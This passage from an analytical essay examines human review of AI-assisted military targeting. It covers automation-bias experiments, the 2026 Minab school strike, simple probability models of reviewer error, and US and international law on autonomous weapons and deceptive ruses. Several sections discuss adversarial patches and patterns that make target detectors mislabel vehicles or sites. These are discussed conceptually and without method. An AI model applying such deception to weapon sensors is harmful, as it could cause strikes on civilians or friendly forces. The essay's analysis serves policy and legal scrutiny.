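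NGA announced that Maven would begin sending commanders reports generated entirely by machine in 2026, though the announcement alone doesn't show that this has started. Such a report would fall under Danks's exception, because the first person able to question it would be the commander who acts on it.

Even an analyst who checks every alert sees only what the software has flagged. If the detector flags a share $d$ of the tanks and the analyst wrongly rejects a share $w$ of those alerts, the share of tanks that reaches the report is

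$$d(1-w)$$

For a perfect analyst, $w$ is zero and the result is still $d$. If the detector misses 40 tanks in 100, an analyst who checks only alerts misses all 40 too. The analyst would have to open pictures that raised no alert to find them. If one such picture in 10,000 shows a missed tank, an analyst would have to look at about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Checking alerts can catch false targets, but it does almost nothing against an attack that hides a real one.

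Danks's confidence in people also depends on the example being a photograph. Almost anyone can recognise a turtle, but a truck in a SAR picture may appear as a cluster of bright points that changes when the truck turns by a few degrees. Tall objects seem to lean towards the radar, and a smooth road looks black because it reflects the pulse away. People without training usually can't tell what such a picture shows, so they can't spot an absurd label. Trained analysts do much better, but there are far fewer of them.

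### How readily people follow advice

A reviewer who opens the picture may still accept the software's label because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* that this bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the automation raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should trust.

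*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

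Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. If participants changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in roughly 46 percent of those cases.

The 23 percent includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the advice misled participants less often than that. They also had good reason to take advice, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. In the practice rounds they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent.

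After advice from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25 percent for those with more, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A short course might therefore make operators more likely to defer to the software. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is the least certain because there were few of them; only 25 participants answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

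In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers about two-fifths less often than the public in both sets of figures the paper gives. In one set, the cadets changed 14 percent of their answers and the public 23 percent, and in the other, 6.5 and 11.6 percent.

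In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials in these rounds. That total is close to the number of easier rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice, right or wrong, so the advice was probably wrong in only about half of the trials. If so, the public followed nearly one in five pieces of wrong advice.

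Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated. They suggest military education may be the reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at the task. In practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, and Horowitz and Kahn had found that people who did better in practice switched answers less. Timing may also have contributed, since the public took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools.

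The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they were told testing was still under way. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in ordinary conditions, but an adversarial example can fool a detector that has passed its tests, so the same habit would make officers more likely to accept the wrong label.

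Accurate automation can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 999 correct labels has little reason to study the thousandth, so a successful attack on a good detector would be the kind of rare error the analyst is most likely to miss.

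The aircraft experiments may understate this problem, because participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst usually sees the picture with the box and label already on it. But analysts have training and often have more than ten seconds.

Too little trust in an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Patriot crew in 2003 made the opposite mistake and accepted a wrong automatic label. A general instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado but not the airliner.

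### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182, and most of the dead were children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

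Many people suspected AI at first. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts rather than AI for the strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources said that officials had failed to recognise changes in the satellite pictures, and that analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

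Later reports partly clear the analysts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an analyst had noted the changes in 2019. But the analyst used a digital tool not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The military reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

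Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders also had more general warnings in the databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, but bypassed them. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

In September, Bloomberg published an account based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express, the proposed target passed through reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military remained high throughout. The reviewers had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. A single team working round the clock for three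 days would have had about four minutes for each. CENTCOM had also cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI as another cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Some military personnel had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault. IBTimes UK quotes its spokesperson as saying that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

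These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, other people assumed the software would have warned them about it. That would be an error of omission, and it could have happened even if Maven did everything Palantir had promised. Palantir has since developed features for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, according to Bloomberg.

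Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared old and new satellite pictures or found the school online. The online search is the more convincing suggestion, since the school had its own website. In the Vals study, several models marked the school as a target on pictures that showed the wall.

The accounts also differ on how large a role AI had in the campaign. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude ranked targets within Maven, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. Neither account establishes that Claude or any other model chose the school.

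The case is evidence that several people can review a target and all approve the same error. It isn't evidence of an adversarial attack or of distribution shift, because none of these accounts alleges that anyone tampered with an image or a model, or that a detector misclassified the school as a barracks.

The Pentagon's report could settle much of the dispute, especially if it shows which records and warnings each reviewer saw. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. They said the investigation was still under way, although other officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

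### Five reviewers and one record

Like drones that share a model, reviewers add protection only if they can make different mistakes. Suppose that each of $k$ reviewers misses an error with probability $m$, independently of the others. But in a share $c$ of cases, all of them rely on the same wrong record and none can notice the error. The chance that the error gets past everyone is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

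If five fully independent reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors, only one error in 3,125 would get past all of them. But if they rely on a shared record that misleads all of them in 5 percent of cases, about 5 percent of errors get through. Adding five more reviewers would make almost no difference, because the same record would mislead them too.

An army can reduce $c$ by giving at least one reviewer a source that the others haven't used. At Minab, this could have been a recent satellite picture or an ordinary web search. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check every target against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person for review.

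If an altered picture causes a detector to label a truck as a launcher, and five officers approve the resulting map symbol without opening the original image, all five approvals depend on that one detector. An officer who opens the image may see a truck. But if an intruder has pasted a realistic launcher into the file, the officer also needs a picture from another sensor.

### Whether a person makes the system safer

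Amoroso and colleagues describe human control as a "fail-safe" against adversarial attacks and other unexpected errors. A fail-safe device returns a system to a harmless state when something goes wrong, as a train's air brakes engage when the pressure drops. Human review works this way only if the strike is stopped when there is doubt. CNN's sources say the opposite happened with the strikes in Iran, which commanders approved despite warnings in the databases.

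Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines may one day make fewer mistakes than competent and conscientious soldiers. Amoroso and colleagues call this speculation about a distant future. They add that even a better machine could make disastrous errors when conditions change, which a person might prevent.

Both sides could be right, because a person can correct a machine's errors and also introduce new ones. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share $r$ of those errors but wrongly overrules a share $v$ of the correct labels. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

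$$e\,r > (1-e)\,v$$

Suppose the reviewer corrects 80 percent of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong 20 percent of the time, review reduces total errors as long as the reviewer overrules fewer than 20 percent of its correct labels. If the machine is wrong only 1 percent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.8 percent. A reviewer who reduces errors when the machine is inaccurate may therefore increase them when it is accurate.

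This calculation counts all errors equally, which favours the machine. A reviewer who can refuse attacks but not start them can't add to the attacks on friendly troops that the machine proposes. The errors they add are wrong refusals, which let enemy vehicles escape. An army that considers friendly fire much worse than a missed target has good reason to keep such a reviewer, even if total errors rise.

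That reasoning fails when holding fire is also dangerous. Amoroso and colleagues see no problem with defensive systems that only destroy objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, because these systems protect people by reacting faster than a human could. They still need a way to recognise friendly aircraft.

The number of strikes matters as well. Albergotti compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but he warns that automation allows more strikes. If an army makes 1,000 strikes with a 1 percent error rate, it hits 10 wrong targets. If automation halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, the army hits 15.

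Automation can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that an American corps using Maven performed about as well with 20 people as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 did during the invasion of Iraq. Each remaining person has to judge far more of the work.

### Rules that require predictable weapons

The American rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own target.

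The directive also requires testing to show that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic surroundings against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must review most weapons that select their own targets before development and again before use.

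An adversarial patch is a countermeasure, so a serious test under these rules should include one. But the directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so officials have to decide how much evidence is enough. Even 3,000 trials without a failure would be weak evidence of how the system would perform against an opponent who searches for conditions that make it fail.

The directive governs weapons, so it doesn't cover software that only marks vehicles on a map, even if an officer uses the map to order a strike a minute later. Minab suggests that errors at this earlier stage can be just as deadly.

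Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to review new weapons and determine whether their use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A weapon is unlawful if its users can't direct it at a specific military target, so the lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon need to know how reliably its detector distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones.

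One legal review of a rifle may be enough for decades. But if an army retrains a detector every month, lawyers have to decide which changes are large enough to require another review, and they need new test results each time.

In its 2021 position, summarised by Amoroso and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects their users can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an attack, and the situations in which armies may use them. It also says people should be able to supervise these weapons and deactivate them in time.

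If users had to foresee every label, no weapon with a neural-network detector would count as predictable. The Red Cross refers to effects, which is a less demanding standard. A weapon that attacks warships for one hour in a stretch of sea without civilian traffic may have fairly predictable effects even when its individual labels are unpredictable. A weapon using the same detector in a city would not have such predictable effects. Amoroso and colleagues add that an attack on a previously predictable system may suddenly make it unpredictable, so users would also have to consider what an enemy could do to it.

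States have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons that can cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The treaty's 2021 review conference continued the expert talks but gave them no clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. According to Kahn and colleagues, a draft from May 2025 called for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The experts had until the next review conference, in November 2026, to finish their work. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

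By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had also endorsed a political declaration on military AI, separate from the treaty. It urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The cadet study suggests that training may help but doesn't show which kind works. Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that make users check the software's output independently.

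Inspectors would find it difficult to verify compliance with any rule about human control. Amoroso and colleagues point out that inspectors can't tell from the outside of a weapon whether a person approved the target, and that its owner can change the software after an inspection. They support a proposal for weapons to record evidence of the operator's part in each attack. An international body could ask for the record if it had good reason to suspect a violation. If the record also included the image and the version of the model, investigators would have much of what they need to distinguish an engineered error from an ordinary one.

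### Lawful and unlawful ways to deceive a sensor

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information as lawful ruses of war. A patch that hides a tank from a detector serves the same purpose as a camouflage net, so the same rule should apply.

The article prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting them to believe that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that belief. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy. Other rules forbid misusing the red cross and similar emblems, even when nobody is hurt.

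Computed patterns can deceive a detector without deceiving any person, and the drafters in 1977 had no reason to consider whether this is perfidy. Suppose a pattern makes a detector label a rocket launcher "ambulance", while people see only coloured blotches, and the launcher's crew uses this protection to get close and attack. It makes more sense to treat the deception as perfidy, although one could argue that the crew betrayed nobody's trust because no person believed the launcher was an ambulance. The opposing army relied on its detector to spare ambulances. After such an attack it might stop sparing real ones, and preventing this is a main purpose of the rule.

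A different rule in the protocol forbids states from using an opponent's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms during attacks, or to shield or assist military operations. An army that copied its enemy's markings so that autonomous weapons would spare its vehicles would probably break this rule, if a plain recognition panel counts as a military emblem. The United States takes a narrower view and objects mainly to using enemy uniforms and insignia in combat.

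| Deception | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| A patch hides a tank from a detector | Lawful camouflage |
| A pattern in an empty field registers as a launcher | Lawful decoy |
| A launcher registers as an ambulance and then attacks | Perfidy, if deceiving a machine counts |
| Vehicles carry the opponent's markings during an attack | Unlawful, if the markings are military emblems |
| A pattern makes an opponent's weapon attack its own trucks | Lawful in principle |
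| A pattern makes a schoolyard register as tanks | Unlawful if it deliberately exposes the children to attack |

The last two rows correspond to Alhajjar's scenarios. Tricking an army into firing on its own trucks doesn't involve a false claim to legal protection, and the trucks are military targets. An army should therefore expect even a law-abiding opponent to try it. Drawing fire onto a school would violate the duty to spare civilians, whether the enemy used paint, a decoy or a false radio message.
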